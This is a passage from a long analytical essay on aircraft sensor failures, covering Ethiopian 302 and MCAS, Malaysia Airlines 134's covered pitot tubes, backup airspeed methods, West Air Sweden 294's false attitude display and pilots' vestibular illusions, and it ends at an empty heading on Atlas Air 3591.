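After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines about the nose-down trim and pointed pilots to the existing runaway stabiliser checklist. The Ethiopian crew had guidance that the Lion Air crew had not received. The Ethiopian captain, aged 29, had flown 8,122 hours, including 103 on the MAX. The first officer had flown 361 hours in total.

SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the Ethiopian report of December 2022. The left angle-of-attack reading became false seconds after lift-off. The captain's column shook, and his flight director bars dropped to 10 degrees below the horizon. The first officer's displays remained correct. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, which stayed on for about half a minute after the third attempt. MCAS activated after the autopilot disengaged. SKYbrary states that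 MCAS worked only with the autopilot on, but KNKT's description of the software and Boeing's bulletin both say that it worked in manual flight.

Four movements of the stabiliser followed:

- The first lasted nine seconds and lowered the setting from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain trimmed up briefly about three seconds after it ended.
- The second took it to 0.4. The captain trimmed up again, asked the first officer to help, and recovered to 2.3.
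- MCAS commanded a third, but the stabiliser did not move, because the crew had used the cutout switches.
- The fourth came about two and a half minutes later. The crew made two very short nose-up trim inputs, which moved the stabiliser slightly, so the motor must have had power again. Five seconds later MCAS moved the setting from 2.3 to 1.0, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

The crew had used the cutout switches, the main step in Boeing's bulletin, but with the trim at 2.3 units, half its starting value. The engines were still at take-off power, and the load on the stabiliser grew as the aircraft accelerated past its 340-knot limit. The Ethiopian investigators concluded that turning the trim wheel by hand would have taken too much force and too much time. The bulletin allowed pilots to stop and reverse the trim with their electric switches, then required them to use the cutout switches.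 The order mattered because cutting the power also removed the easiest way to restore the trim.

Shortly before the final dive, both pilots said "left alpha vane", another name for the left angle-of-attack sensor. They had correctly identified the faulty component, but they could no longer control the aircraft.

The investigators disagreed about how much of this to attribute to the crew.

| | Main explanation | Crew and airline |
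|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian investigators | Repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by a false angle | All ten contributing factors concern the aircraft, Boeing's assessments or Boeing's training |
| US investigators (NTSB) | MCAS, together with the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust | Airline had not prepared its crews to apply the bulletin |
| French investigators (BEA) | MCAS, with the crew's actions also part of the chain | Captain insisted on the autopilot, trimmed too little and left the power up |

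The Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB also disagreed about how the sensor was damaged. The Ethiopians had no evidence that explained it, while the NTSB thought a foreign object had struck the sensor. The NTSB complained that Ethiopia had neither adopted its comments on the draft nor attached them to the final report, as international rules require.

The NTSB claims that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. Flight 043 supports this, as do KNKT's simulator sessions, in which the runaway stabiliser procedure solved the problem. The French criticism of the first minute is also persuasive, because the stall and unreliable airspeed procedures applied before MCAS activated, and the crew carried out neither. The Ethiopian investigators asked instead why one failed sensor could put an airliner in a state that only a quick and well-ordered response could correct.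 The two findings are compatible, but the Ethiopian report is weak in claiming that recovery was impossible, and the NTSB makes too little allowance for the alarms that sounded at the same time.

### Pilots as the safeguard

When Boeing assessed the MAX, it considered a false activation of MCAS and assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it with the control column and electric trim, and use the runaway stabiliser checklist if it continued. US guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a response within four seconds. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

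| Case | Time from start of MCAS to nose-up electric trim |
|---|---|
| Assumption | 4 seconds |
| Flight 610, first activation | About 11 seconds |
| Flight 610, next 21 activations | 1 to 6 seconds, median 4 |
| Flight 610, after the first officer took over | 2 to 9 seconds |
| Flight 302, first activation | About 12 seconds |

The figures for the two flights come from KNKT's and SKYbrary's sequences of events, to the nearest second or so. They measure only when pilots used the trim switch, and pilots pulled on the control column sooner.

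Once the captain of Flight 610 knew what to expect, he reacted on average as fast as Boeing had assumed, but the aircraft still crashed into the sea. A prompt response stopped only one movement, because MCAS then reset itself and began again from the new position. Boeing's four-second assumption therefore covers only the easier half of the pilots' task. They also had to conclude that the trim itself had failed and switch off its motor, which the crew of Flight 610 did not do during about six and a half minutes of repeated activations.

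Pilots differ from the sensor that feeds MCAS, and they had sources that the false angle did not touch, so they could in principle add information. But the false angle also made them worse at using it. It shook the column, set off the disagreement messages and sent the first officer to a long checklist that dealt with something else. In the terms of a safety calculation:

chance of a crash = chance of a false angle × chance that the crew fails, given a false angle

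Testing crews with a simulated trim fault and no other alarms doesn't measure the second factor, because it doesn't show how often they would miss the fault amid other alarms. According to SKYbrary, the Ethiopian investigation found that Boeing had not evaluated all the alerts that could accompany a sensor failure. If, for illustration, crews miss a lone trim fault once in 1,000 times but one time in three amid the alarms, the risk is more than 300 times higher than calculated. A false angle reading triggered MCAS on three flights, and two of them ended in crashes. Three flights, two of them on the same aircraft, are far too few to give a rate, but the outcomes don't fit an assumption that crews nearly always succeed.

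In simulator sessions, pilots could hold the aircraft as long as they trimmed back fully after each activation. After two full activations without any trim, one participant found the column "too heavy". Each incomplete correction therefore made the aircraft harder to control, and a pilot who took over late, as the first officer of Flight 610 did, had less time to learn this.

### Two sensors and limited authority

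Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS in three main ways:

- The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight.
- It activates only once for each genuine high-angle event.
- It can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column alone.

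Comparing two sensors cannot show which is wrong, but MCAS is needed only in rare manoeuvres, so switching it off when the sensors conflict does little harm. The limits on its authority protect the crew even if both sensors are wrong in the same way, for example because of a shared calibration error. Boeing also made the disagreement alert work on every MAX, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again. Merging the two readings into one value would have hidden the conflict, a trade-off also present in the Airbus cases.

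The 2020 design still left a crew with a false stall warning, false speed limits and a long checklist. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a second redesign, the enhanced angle-of-attack system, which adds five monitors meant to catch the bad reading before it spreads. They test whether a vane behaves as the physics of flight requires. For example, a vane should briefly swing to a high value as the nose rises on take-off, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A vane that jumps to a very high angle and loses its heating current has probably been hit by a bird.

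When a vane fails a test, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and an AOA FAIL message shows both pilots whether the left or right vane failed. Unlike a comparison between two sensors, such a test can identify the faulty one. The Lion Air sensor would very probably have failed the second test, because it read 18 degrees while the aircraft was flying at about 300 knots. The crew can also stop a false column shake with a new switch, which Canada's regulator had demanded.

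Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation, and report that the monitors would have caught every angle-of-attack sensor failure in those records. Boeing checked the monitors itself, against past failures, some of which the engineers knew about when they designed the monitors. A vane that froze in cruise at a normal angle, as on the XL Airways and Lufthansa Airbuses, would pass the three tests that Boeing describes, though the other two might catch it. The engineers present the switch as a backup in case the monitors miss something.

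Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* calls the system a third source of angle-of-attack data, but Boeing's article describes tests on the two existing vanes. Such tests can reject a bad vane but don't provide an independent measurement to replace it. Some other aircraft can replace bad airspeed data because they calculate a backup speed without pitot pressure.

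### Certification and retrofit in 2026

The enhanced angle-of-attack system comes with the largest MAX, the 737-10, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026. The FAA had made the system a condition of approval, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that Boeing expects to deliver the first aircraft in 2027.

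The approval also started the clock for the older models. A US law of December 2022 requires every MAX to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out two deadlines, which now fall as follows:

- From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX that lacks the enhancements.
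- From October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX without them under US rules.

Boeing must pay for the retrofit. It plans to fit the system to all new MAXs now that the 737-10 has approval, and to offer a conversion for those already in service. The FAA still has to certify the design changes for the other models. It approved the smallest of them, the 737-7, on 3 August 2026 with updated flight control software and crew alerts, but FAA (2026), the statement issued that day, does not mention the enhanced angle-of-attack system. Until they are converted, MAXs already in service fly with the 2020 version of MCAS, and their crews must still work through the longer checklist when one vane gives false readings.

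## Backup speed indications and the Malaysia Airlines flight from Brisbane (2018)

When every pitot tube fails, a crew can still find a safe speed using sensors that do not measure the pressure of the oncoming air. On the night of 18 July 2018, Malaysia Airlines Flight 134, an Airbus A330 with 229 people on board, took off from Brisbane for Kuala Lumpur with covers over all three pitot tubes. The pilots never had a usable airspeed reading but landed safely back at Brisbane an hour later.

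### Covers against wasps

Mud wasps at Brisbane Airport nest in pitot tubes and can block one in about 20 minutes, so engineers there often cover the tubes while an aircraft is at the gate. ATSB's *Airspeed indication failure on take-off involving Airbus A330, 9M-MTK* (2022) reports 15 earlier take-offs of large airliners from Brisbane with a blocked pitot system, each with only one tube affected. A nest therefore usually leaves the crew with two good airspeed sources. The covers were a sensible defence against the wasps, but on the Malaysia Airlines flight everyone forgot to remove them, and all three sources failed together.

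Four inspections should have revealed the covers. The airline's engineer shone a torch on the tubes, saw the covers, meant to ask about them and forgot. The captain's torch passed briefly over one tube during a hurried walk-around. Nobody did the other two inspections, because each person thought it was someone else's job. The first officer answered "removed" to the checklist item on landing gear pins and covers, but that answer could be no more reliable than the captain's walk-around. The ground coordinator assumed a colleague had done the outside checks and told the crew they were complete.

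After a later incident at Brisbane involving Singapore Airlines, the ATSB found that the same engineering contractor still had no acceptable way to account for its equipment, including covers, before an aircraft left the gate.

### Twenty-seven seconds on the runway

The A330 shows a red flag instead of an airspeed if the reading is below 30 knots when the ground speed passes 50 knots. From that point, the crew had 27 seconds before the aircraft reached its decision speed of 153 knots, beyond which it could not safely stop on the runway.

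| Time | Ground speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31:16 | 50 knots | Red flags replace the airspeed on both main displays |
| 23:31:18 | 57 knots | Captain says "speed, speed" |
| 23:31:28 | 100 knots | Captain calls "one hundred knots", and the first officer sounds confused |
| 23:31:40 | 142 knots | First officer suggests switching to the third air data unit |
| 23:31:43 | 153 knots | Decision speed |
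| 23:31:46 | 162 knots | First officer starts to raise the nose |

The captain noticed the flag within two seconds but spoke much more quietly than at any other point in the take-off, and the first officer, who was flying and mostly looking outside, apparently did not take it in. The call at 100 knots should have exposed the fault, because the other pilot has to check it against a second airspeed display. But the ATSB thinks the captain took the figure from the ground speed, which was correct and, in the light wind, almost equal to the airspeed. The captain did not say where the figure came from, so after the call everything seemed normal to the first officer, until a look at the display showed a flag.

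No alarm sounded during this time. One of the A330's airspeed alerts compares the three speeds, but only if all are above 30 knots. The computers suppress another during take-off, and a third responds to a fault in an air data unit, not to a covered tube. The pilots had never practised losing their airspeed indications on the runway. Airbus wants crews to stop above 100 knots only for a few serious problems. Only the captain could decide to stop, but the captain never called "stop" or "go", so the first officer continued the take-off.

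Other crews have reacted similarly. Of eight take-offs on which an Airbus had more than one false airspeed, crews stopped only one at low speed and two above 100 knots, and continued the other five, including Flight 134.

### An hour without airspeed

During the climb, the main displays mostly showed the red flag and sometimes a very low speed. The readings did not rise with height, so the covers evidently did not seal the tubes as tightly as the blockage did on the Birgenair 757. The stall warning was probably silent, as it was on Air France 447 once the measured speeds fell below 60 knots.

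The first officer flew by attitude and engine power, with the nose about 9 to 13 degrees up. The emergency drill required 15 degrees and full thrust, but neither pilot called for it. The ATSB later worked out that the aircraft never came near a stall, though it probably exceeded its flap speed limit by up to 14 knots.

The crew levelled off at about 11,000 feet and moved a switch to feed the third air data unit to each pilot's display in turn. They concluded that all three sources were wrong. The next step was to switch off all three units, and no procedure allowed them to turn the units back on in flight, so they swapped roles to check each other. The captain flew while the first officer reread the procedure, confirmed the action and pressed the switches, 12 minutes after the take-off began.

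Switching off the units brought up the backup speed scale, a coloured band on each main display. It also left the crew without pressure altitude, normal landing gear extension, nose wheel steering or automatic cabin pressure control. The controller read out ground speeds from radar, and one pilot read out pitch and thrust values from the handbook. The aircraft landed at a ground speed of 152 knots, 24.5 tonnes over its maximum landing weight. The airline's engineer, who was travelling as a passenger, then leaned out of a cockpit window and saw the covers.

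The ATSB concluded that the backup scale had almost certainly made the crew's work much easier. The crew were also helped by clear weather, light winds and airspeed readings that were obviously wrong. The flight is therefore weaker evidence of how a crew would cope if its instruments agreed on a wrong but plausible speed.

### Tables of pitch and thrust

In steady level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so pitch (the nose angle) and thrust determine an aircraft's speed. Barthe (2007), in Airbus's safety magazine, describes the handbook table based on this. The pilot finds the row for the aircraft's weight, altitude and flap setting, sets the pitch and engine fan speed listed there, and waits for the aircraft to settle. If it is flying too slowly for that pitch, the wings produce too little lift, so the aircraft sinks and gains speed.

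A330 crews memorise three pitch and thrust settings to use when airspeed readings become unreliable, until they can open a handbook: 15 degrees and full thrust just after take-off, 10 degrees and climb thrust up to 10,000 feet, and 5 degrees above that.

The table cannot fail in flight, but the pilot needs correct inputs to use it. Attitude comes from the inertial units, weight from figures the crew entered before departure, and altitude usually from the static ports. A crew with blocked static ports, like Aeroperu's, could not be sure of choosing the right row.

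### From angle of attack to a speed

A wing with a given flap setting stalls at about the same angle of attack whether the aircraft is heavy or light. The backup speed scale relies on this, so it does not need the aircraft's weight. It marks the current angle on a band that is green where the speed is safe and red where it is not. An Airbus representative summed this up to FlightGlobal as "fly the green". Pilots are not allowed to use the speedbrakes with the scale, because these change the relation between angle and speed.

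Airbus offered the backup speed scale as an option on the A330 from 2006, at a reported price of about €300,000 per aircraft. The ATSB cites Air France 447, which did not have the scale, to illustrate its value. That example is doubtful, because crews could use the scale only below 25,000 feet. Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings at 35,000 feet and had stalled long before it fell to 25,000 feet.

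Newer systems turn the angle into a number. Boeing's 787 has such a calculated speed, usually called synthetic airspeed, and Airbus calls its version digital backup speed. Both rest on the lift equation:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient measures how hard the wing is working, and for a given flap setting it depends mainly on the angle of attack. In flight, lift equals the weight times the load factor, which is 1 in steady level flight and about 1.15 in a 30-degree banked turn. Solving for speed gives:

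speed = √(2 × load factor × weight ÷ (air density × wing area × lift coefficient))

The computer reads the angle from the vanes, looks up the lift coefficient, takes the load factor from the accelerometers and applies the weight. Flight 134 weighed about 211,500 kilograms when it landed, a force of 2.07 million newtons. An A330's wing area is about 362 square metres, and air at sea level has a density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. If the vane's angle corresponds to a lift coefficient of 1.5, a plausible value with the flaps out, then:

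speed = √(2 × 2,070,000 ÷ (1.225 × 362 × 1.5)) ≈ 79 metres per second, or about 153 knots

This is close to the recorded ground speed of 152 knots, but the lift coefficient is an assumption, so the match illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

In the equation, speed depends on the square root of the weight, so a crew that had entered the maximum landing weight of 187,000 kilograms would have seen about 144 knots, nine knots too low. An error in the angle of attack has a larger effect in cruise, where the wing works at a small angle. If the lift coefficient there is 0.5 and each degree adds 0.1, a vane reading one degree too high would make a true speed of 272 knots appear as about 248.

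A frozen vane, as on Lufthansa 1829, would be worse, because in steady flight the calculated speed would stay reassuringly constant however much the aircraft slowed down.

Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* gives the accuracy of the digital backup speed as plus or minus 15 knots, and the display strikes through the last digit as a reminder of this. Unlike the old scale, the digital backup speed works at every altitude. Pilots can turn it on and off with a button, so they can return to the more precise measurement once ice in a pitot tube clears, which it usually does by itself.

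### Ground speed and wind

To turn a satellite or inertial ground speed into an airspeed, a pilot has to allow for the wind and then for the thinner air at altitude. For example, an aircraft at 11,000 feet with a ground speed of 300 knots and a 10-knot headwind has a true airspeed of 310 knots. The air there has about 72% of its sea-level density, so a working airspeed indicator would show roughly

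310 × √0.72 ≈ 263 knots

The wind was light on Flight 134, so ground speed was a good guide to airspeed on the runway and during the approach. In a jet stream, a 50-knot error in the wind estimate causes an error of about the same size in the true airspeed calculated from ground speed. Spoofing can corrupt satellite-derived ground speed, but radar gives a separate measurement where it is available.

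| Reference | Inputs that can still mislead | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and thrust table | Attitude, weight, altitude | In flight, including Flight 134 |
| Backup speed scale | Angle-of-attack vanes | In flight, on Flight 134 |
| Digital backup speed | Vanes, weight, accelerometers | In airline service |
| Ground speed and wind | Satellite or inertial data, wind estimate | In flight, on Flight 134 |

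### Backups that misled crews

Standby instruments and alternate sources have also given crews false information. In 2012, an Airbus A330 left Jeddah with the captain's airspeed reading 20 to 30 knots too low and the standby 30 to 50 knots too low, and the crew turned back. Someone had earlier switched on the heating while the pitot tubes were covered, and debris from the damaged covers had got into all three systems. A pilot who used the standby to choose between the two main displays would have chosen the wrong one.

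In 2013, after an A330 crew rejected a take-off, engineers at Brisbane suspected an air data unit, swapped it with another and released the aircraft. The swap did not fix the fault because a wasp nest was blocking the captain's pitot tube. The captain's airspeed was still wrong on the second take-off, and the pilots said they noticed only after passing the decision speed.

Pilots can also switch their own display to a good source while the automation keeps using the bad one. The crew of the Boeing 757 from Accra in 2009 selected the alternate source and thought this had removed the false speed from the aircraft's computers. But the flight management computers were still using it, so they detected an overspeed that did not exist and commanded the nose up.

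The Boeing 787 shows that an aircraft can have a good backup speed indication and still show its crew a false speed until something triggers the switch to the backup. In 2016 the FAA had reports of three flights on which the displayed airspeed suddenly fell far below the real one, probably because water or ice had affected two or three tubes at once. The 787 normally sends the same airspeed to both pilots, so comparing the two displays would not have helped. According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016), one pilot overrode the autopilot and pushed the nose down hard, which could overstress an aircraft that is really flying fast. In the directive, the FAA told crews to avoid abrupt control movements when the airspeed drops suddenly. The directive concerned the ordinary display, which could show the false speed before the computers detected it. In 2020 the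 FAA required new flight control software, partly because of the same problem.

### Who makes the switch

Designers can let the computer replace a bad airspeed or ask the pilot to do it. On the A350, the computers monitor the air data and change the displayed speed automatically, and Airbus is bringing the same function to the A380. According to Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025), the aircraft drops the faulty sensor and, if every pitot tube is wrong, shows a speed computed from other sensors.

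On A320s and A330s with the digital backup speed, the pilots switch to it themselves. A message shows the state of the three measured speeds and the calculated one, recommends a source and, if necessary, prompts the pilots to press the backup button. The pilots can see that the sources conflict and can reject the recommendation, but they need time to read the message. The crew of Flight 134 had that time, but on Air France 447 only about 47 seconds passed between the loss of the autopilot and the continuous stall warning.

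Automatic switching saves those seconds, but it also leaves the computer to determine which source is false. If only one measured speed remains, the software compares it with the calculated speed, so a frozen vane could make a good pitot tube look faulty. The crew might then see a steady but wrong speed, with no sign of the reading it replaced.

The upgraded software also lets the autopilot and automatic thrust keep working on the digital backup speed alone. This helps, because the autopilot's sudden disconnection startled the Air France crew. But the automation and the pilots' displays then depend on the same calculated speed. If that speed fails as well, the autopilot can still hold level flight and heading in some conditions, while the automatic thrust aims for the middle of the safe speed range.

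Airbus also proposes to take airspeed from sensors in the engines, which it says are less sensitive to debris than pitot tubes. But people can leave engine sensors covered by mistake too. In 2021, engineers in Los Angeles found maintenance tape over the engine static ports of a 787 that had flown there from Melbourne.

Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports that airlines had fitted the package containing the digital backup speed to 31% of the A320 family and 11% of A330s, and that the function activates more than once a day across the fleet. The activation count shows that the system is used regularly, but not how often it prevented a mistake or activated needlessly. Airbus was also promoting the upgrade to its customers.

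### Testing sensors against the aircraft's motion

Software can also look for sensors whose readings do not fit the way the aircraft is moving. Varela (2019), in *Too many airplane systems rely on too few sensors*, describes a program that his team wrote after the airspeed indicator of his own Cessna froze. In simplified form, it calculates

error = measured airspeed − (ground speed − tailwind)

If all three inputs are right, the error stays near zero. If one is wrong, the pattern of the error depends on which one. A poor wind forecast, for instance, tends to give a modest, lasting error, while a blocked tube can give a huge one within seconds.

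Varela's team ran the program on data recorded during the Air France 447 accident. The pitot tubes had suddenly shown 180 knots instead of 480, while the ground speed was 490 and the forecast tailwind 10:

180 − (490 − 10) = −300 knots

The program identified the pitot failure and estimated the true airspeed within five seconds. It also recognised when the tubes had thawed, about 40 seconds after they froze. The aircraft's own computers had rejected the faulty speeds sooner than the program did, and the crew soon knew they had lost their speed readings. So the program's airspeed estimate, and its confirmation that the readings were reliable again, would have been more useful to them than its warning.

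Varela's team ran this test after the accident, when they already knew the fault, and the wind forecast for the flight was good. The program also covers only steady, level cruise, but the pilot of Flight 447 began to climb within seconds of the failure.

The team also applied the lift equation to Tuninter Flight 1153, which ran out of fuel and ditched in the Mediterranean in 2005, killing 16 of the 39 people on board. Mechanics had fitted the wrong fuel gauge, which showed 2,700 kilograms when the tanks held 550. The program used the correct airspeed and the way the aircraft flew to detect that it was lighter than the gauge implied. Synthetic airspeed does the reverse, using the weight to replace a false speed, and the equation cannot correct both values at once.

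*An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures* (Porcescu, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a newer method intended to handle several faulty sensors at once. It uses Kalman filters, which predict an aircraft's next state from its motion and then correct the prediction with new measurements. Its double-model approach compares two explanations of the readings, one in which the sensors are healthy and one in which they are faulty, and favours the one that predicts the readings better. Three such estimators run in parallel, one each for the captain's, first officer's and standby sensors, and the system takes the median of their results.

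Porcescu tested the design in real time in SESAME, a detailed Airbus simulation environment, on faults that Airbus had defined, including simultaneous blockages, frozen signals and constant errors. The design recovered the true airspeed and angle of attack even when every physical sensor was faulty in a different way. These tests covered far more kinds of failure than the single recorded flight on which Varela's team tested its pitot check, but engineers chose the faults in advance, and Porcescu did not test the design in flight.

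Airlines' need for such software depends partly on how often blocked tubes give similar wrong readings. In a 2019 article quoted by the ATSB, Airbus argued that several tubes can never keep exactly the same obstruction, so their readings will eventually diverge and the computers will reject them. That may be true of most blockages, but wrong speeds can do harm even if they agree only briefly. On Air France 447, two similar false readings were enough to bring back the flight director bars, indicating that the pilot should keep climbing.

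## Pilots' own senses and the loss of West Air Sweden 294 (2016)

Most backups for a lost airspeed reading assume that the attitude display is correct. On the night of 8 January 2016, that display failed on West Air Sweden Flight 294, a Canadair CRJ200 carrying mail from Oslo to Tromsø in northern Norway. The aircraft was level at 33,000 feet when the captain's screen showed the nose rising steeply. The captain pushed the nose down to stop a climb that was not happening. Eighty seconds after the fault began, the aircraft hit the ground in the mountains of northern Sweden, killing both pilots.

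### Three attitude displays

The CRJ200 has two inertial units. One normally feeds the captain's display and the other the co-pilot's, and a separate standby instrument gives a third attitude reading. SHK's *Accident in Oajevágge, Norrbotten County, Sweden on 8 January 2016* (2016), the Swedish accident investigators' final report, concludes that the captain's unit malfunctioned internally. Each unit tests its own output, and if the captain's unit had failed its test, a red flag would have replaced the attitude reading on the captain's display. Instead, the unit sent a false pitch angle marked as valid. The manufacturer could not reproduce the fault, and nobody found the unit's memory.

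The flight recorder took its attitude data from the same unit, so it stored the same false attitude the captain saw. The investigators had to calculate the real pitch angle from sensors unaffected by the fault. They did this once from airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, and again from airspeed and an accelerometer, and the results largely agreed. The aircraft's manufacturer also simulated the flight from the recorded positions of the control surfaces, and the co-pilot's readings below come from that simulation.

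| Seconds | Captain's display | Co-pilot's display | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nose starts to rise from 1 degree | Level | Level, autopilot on |
| 2 | 15 degrees nose-up | Level | Level |
| 4–5 | Past 30 degrees, red arrows pointing down | Still near level | Autopilot off, nose starting down |
| 13 | Red arrows pointing down | 20 degrees nose-down, red arrows pointing up | Diving |
| 17 | False | Probably correct | Passes its maximum operating speed |
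| 23 | False | Probably correct | Mach 0.91, beyond its design diving speed |

The flight recorders did not capture the standby instrument's readings, but SHK assumes that the instrument worked. If so, two of the three displays were right. The pilots could have used a switch between the seats to feed both main screens from the good unit. Investigators confirmed in a simulator that each pilot could see the other's screen without turning his head.

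The pilots never compared the displays aloud. The captain exclaimed after two seconds and the co-pilot after nine. At 13 seconds the co-pilot said "come up", which was correct, but the captain's screen still showed the nose far too high. The co-pilot then told him to turn right, and a few seconds later to turn left, while an automated voice called "bank angle". That warning took its data from the co-pilot's inertial unit, so the fault did not affect it, but it did not indicate which way to turn. The investigators thought that by 23 seconds the crew had little chance of recovering.

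### The caution that vanished

A yellow PIT caution appears on both main screens when their pitch angles differ by more than 4 degrees. However, a "declutter" function removes secondary information from the screens at extreme attitudes so that pilots can concentrate on recovering. It activates at 30 degrees nose-up, 20 degrees nose-down or 65 degrees of bank, and it treated the PIT caution as secondary. The false pitch angle on the captain's screen passed 30 degrees within about five seconds, so the fault itself caused the caution to disappear from that screen. The investigators estimate that it flashed there at most four times. The caution apparently stayed on the co-pilot's screen until the aircraft's actual pitch passed 20 degrees nose-down in the dive.

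The caution also came with a chime and a text message on the central alert screen. The autopilot's disconnection alarm had priority over the chime and delayed it, then kept sounding for 18 seconds.

Both pilots had practised this disagreement in the simulator that the airline used, but under easier conditions. The false angle drifted by 8 degrees a minute, 45 times slower than on the flight, and the PIT caution stayed on the screen at extreme attitudes. No manual mentioned that the real aircraft removed the caution at those attitudes. A pilot with that training could reasonably take a missing caution to mean that the two displays agreed.

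SHK asked regulators in Europe, Canada and the United States to make sure that displays keep such cautions visible. That would help, but a lasting alarm may not be enough. In December 1999 a Korean Air Boeing 747 freighter took off from London Stansted in the dark while the captain's display was not showing bank. An alarm sounded several times to warn that the instruments disagreed, and the flight engineer called out the bank, but the captain kept rolling the aircraft. It crashed within a minute, killing all four people on board.

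The Swedish investigators put more weight on what the pilots said to each other. They proposed standard calls for unexpected events, such as "nose high" when a pilot sees the pitch increasing, which the other pilot has to confirm. On Flight 294 the co-pilot would have looked at a display showing level flight and been unable to confirm the call. The call therefore serves as a cross-check without either pilot needing to know which instrument has failed. It would have worked only if the captain had waited for the answer, and the investigators did not test whether a startled pilot would wait.

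### What the captain could feel

For the first few seconds, the captain's body gave him a clue. The false display showed the nose rising at about 6 degrees, or 0.105 radians, per second. If the aircraft's path had curved upwards that fast at its ground speed of 422 knots, or 217 metres per second, the extra force on him would have been

217 × 0.105 ≈ 23 metres per second squared, or about 2.3 g

Together with normal gravity, this would have made him feel more than three times his usual weight, though an aircraft at that height would probably have started to shake or stall first. Either way, a real pitch-up would have been violent, and he felt nothing like that.

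But pilots can easily overlook the absence of a sensation in two or three seconds, and instrument training teaches them not to rely on what they feel. Once the captain pushed the nose down, his sensations came from his own action. The load fell to about −1 g, which lifted both pilots against their seat belts, and loose manuals probably hit the cockpit ceiling. Pushing forward produces this floating feeling whether the aircraft is levelling off from a climb or entering a dive, so the captain could not tell from it which he was doing.

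### The inner ear

Pilots learn to distrust their sense of balance because of how the inner ear works. Its fluid-filled semicircular canals respond to rotation, and its otolith organs respond to gravity and acceleration.

The canals miss slow rotation, typically anything below about 2 degrees per second. An aircraft that rolls at 1 degree per second can reach a 30-degree bank in half a minute without the pilot feeling it. The canals also adapt to a steady turn, because the fluid catches up with the walls. In simplified form,

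felt turn rate = real turn rate × e^(−time ÷ 15 seconds)

The 15 seconds is typical but varies between people. After 30 seconds in a turn of 3 degrees per second, the pilot's sensation of turning has faded to about 0.4 degrees per second, which is too little to notice. When the aircraft straightens out, the canals register a change of 3 degrees per second the other way, so the pilot feels a turn of about 2.6 degrees per second in that direction. A pilot who corrects for this false turn goes back into the original one.

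In a coordinated turn, pilots can't feel the bank from the direction of their weight either, because the combined effect of gravity and the turn still presses them straight down into the seat. At 20 degrees of bank, they feel only 6% heavier.

The otolith organs have another weakness, which is that gravity and acceleration affect them in the same way. When an aircraft accelerates forwards, the seat pushes the pilot forwards while gravity pulls down. The pilot feels a single force tilted backwards, just as if the aircraft were sitting still with its nose up:

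felt pitch = arctan(acceleration ÷ gravity)

An acceleration of 0.1 g feels like a pitch of about 6 degrees, 0.2 g like 11 degrees and 0.3 g like 17 degrees. This somatogravic illusion takes several seconds to build up because the semicircular canals of the inner ear detect no rotation.

Lowering the nose makes the illusion of pitching up worse. Gravity speeds up the pilot and the aircraft equally in a dive, so the pilot does not feel this acceleration. The pilot still feels the engines' forward push, while lowering the nose reduces the pilot's weight in the seat. With a forward force of 0.2 g and half the normal weight, the felt pitch is arctan(0.2 ÷ 0.5), or 22 degrees. If the load becomes negative, the combined force points towards the pilot's head and can make the pilot feel upside down. The pilots of Flight 294 may have felt this, but the aircraft's bank angle at that moment suggests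 the captain did not act on it.

Like the inner ear, an accelerometer can't separate gravity from acceleration. The Swedish investigators had airspeed data from another sensor, so they subtracted the change in airspeed from the accelerometer reading and used the remainder, which was due to gravity, to find the pitch angle. The inner ear can't make this correction because it has no separate measurement to subtract.

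### Twenty pilots without a horizon

*180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954) tested how long pilots could keep control without an outside view. The 20 participants, aged 19 to 60, had no experience of flying on instruments. Each sat beside an instructor in a single-engine Beechcraft Bonanza. Amber plastic over the windows and blue goggles blocked the outside view but let the pilots see the panel. The researchers also covered the artificial horizon, the gyroscopic compass and the climb indicator, leaving a turn needle, a magnetic compass, the altimeter and the airspeed indicator.

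The pilots had to fly straight and level. All 20 lost control, 19 in a diving spiral and one by pulling the nose up almost to a stall. They lost control after between 20 seconds and eight minutes, or 178 seconds on average. Seven lasted no more than 65 seconds.

The spiral began with a slight turn that the pilot did not notice. As the bank increased, the nose dropped and the speed rose. The pilot saw the speed and pulled back, which tightened the spiral.

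The average measures how long the pilots took to reach a set limit, such as a steep bank or a high speed, at which the instructor stopped the trial. The pilots also lacked the instrument that shows attitude directly. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim, which aviation writers often repeat, that an untrained pilot has three minutes left to live. After training that averaged about two hours of simulated instrument flight, the same pilots completed 59 of 60 trials that involved turning back out of imaginary cloud and descending.

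The training taught the pilots to take their hands off the control wheel, set the trim and power to marked positions, and steer with the rudder while watching the turn needle. In an optional trial, two pilots kept their hands on the wheel to smooth out the aircraft's pitching. Their corrections came at the wrong moments and made the pitching worse, so both let go. Bryan and colleagues thought that letting go of the wheel was psychologically the hardest step.

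### Atlas Air 3591

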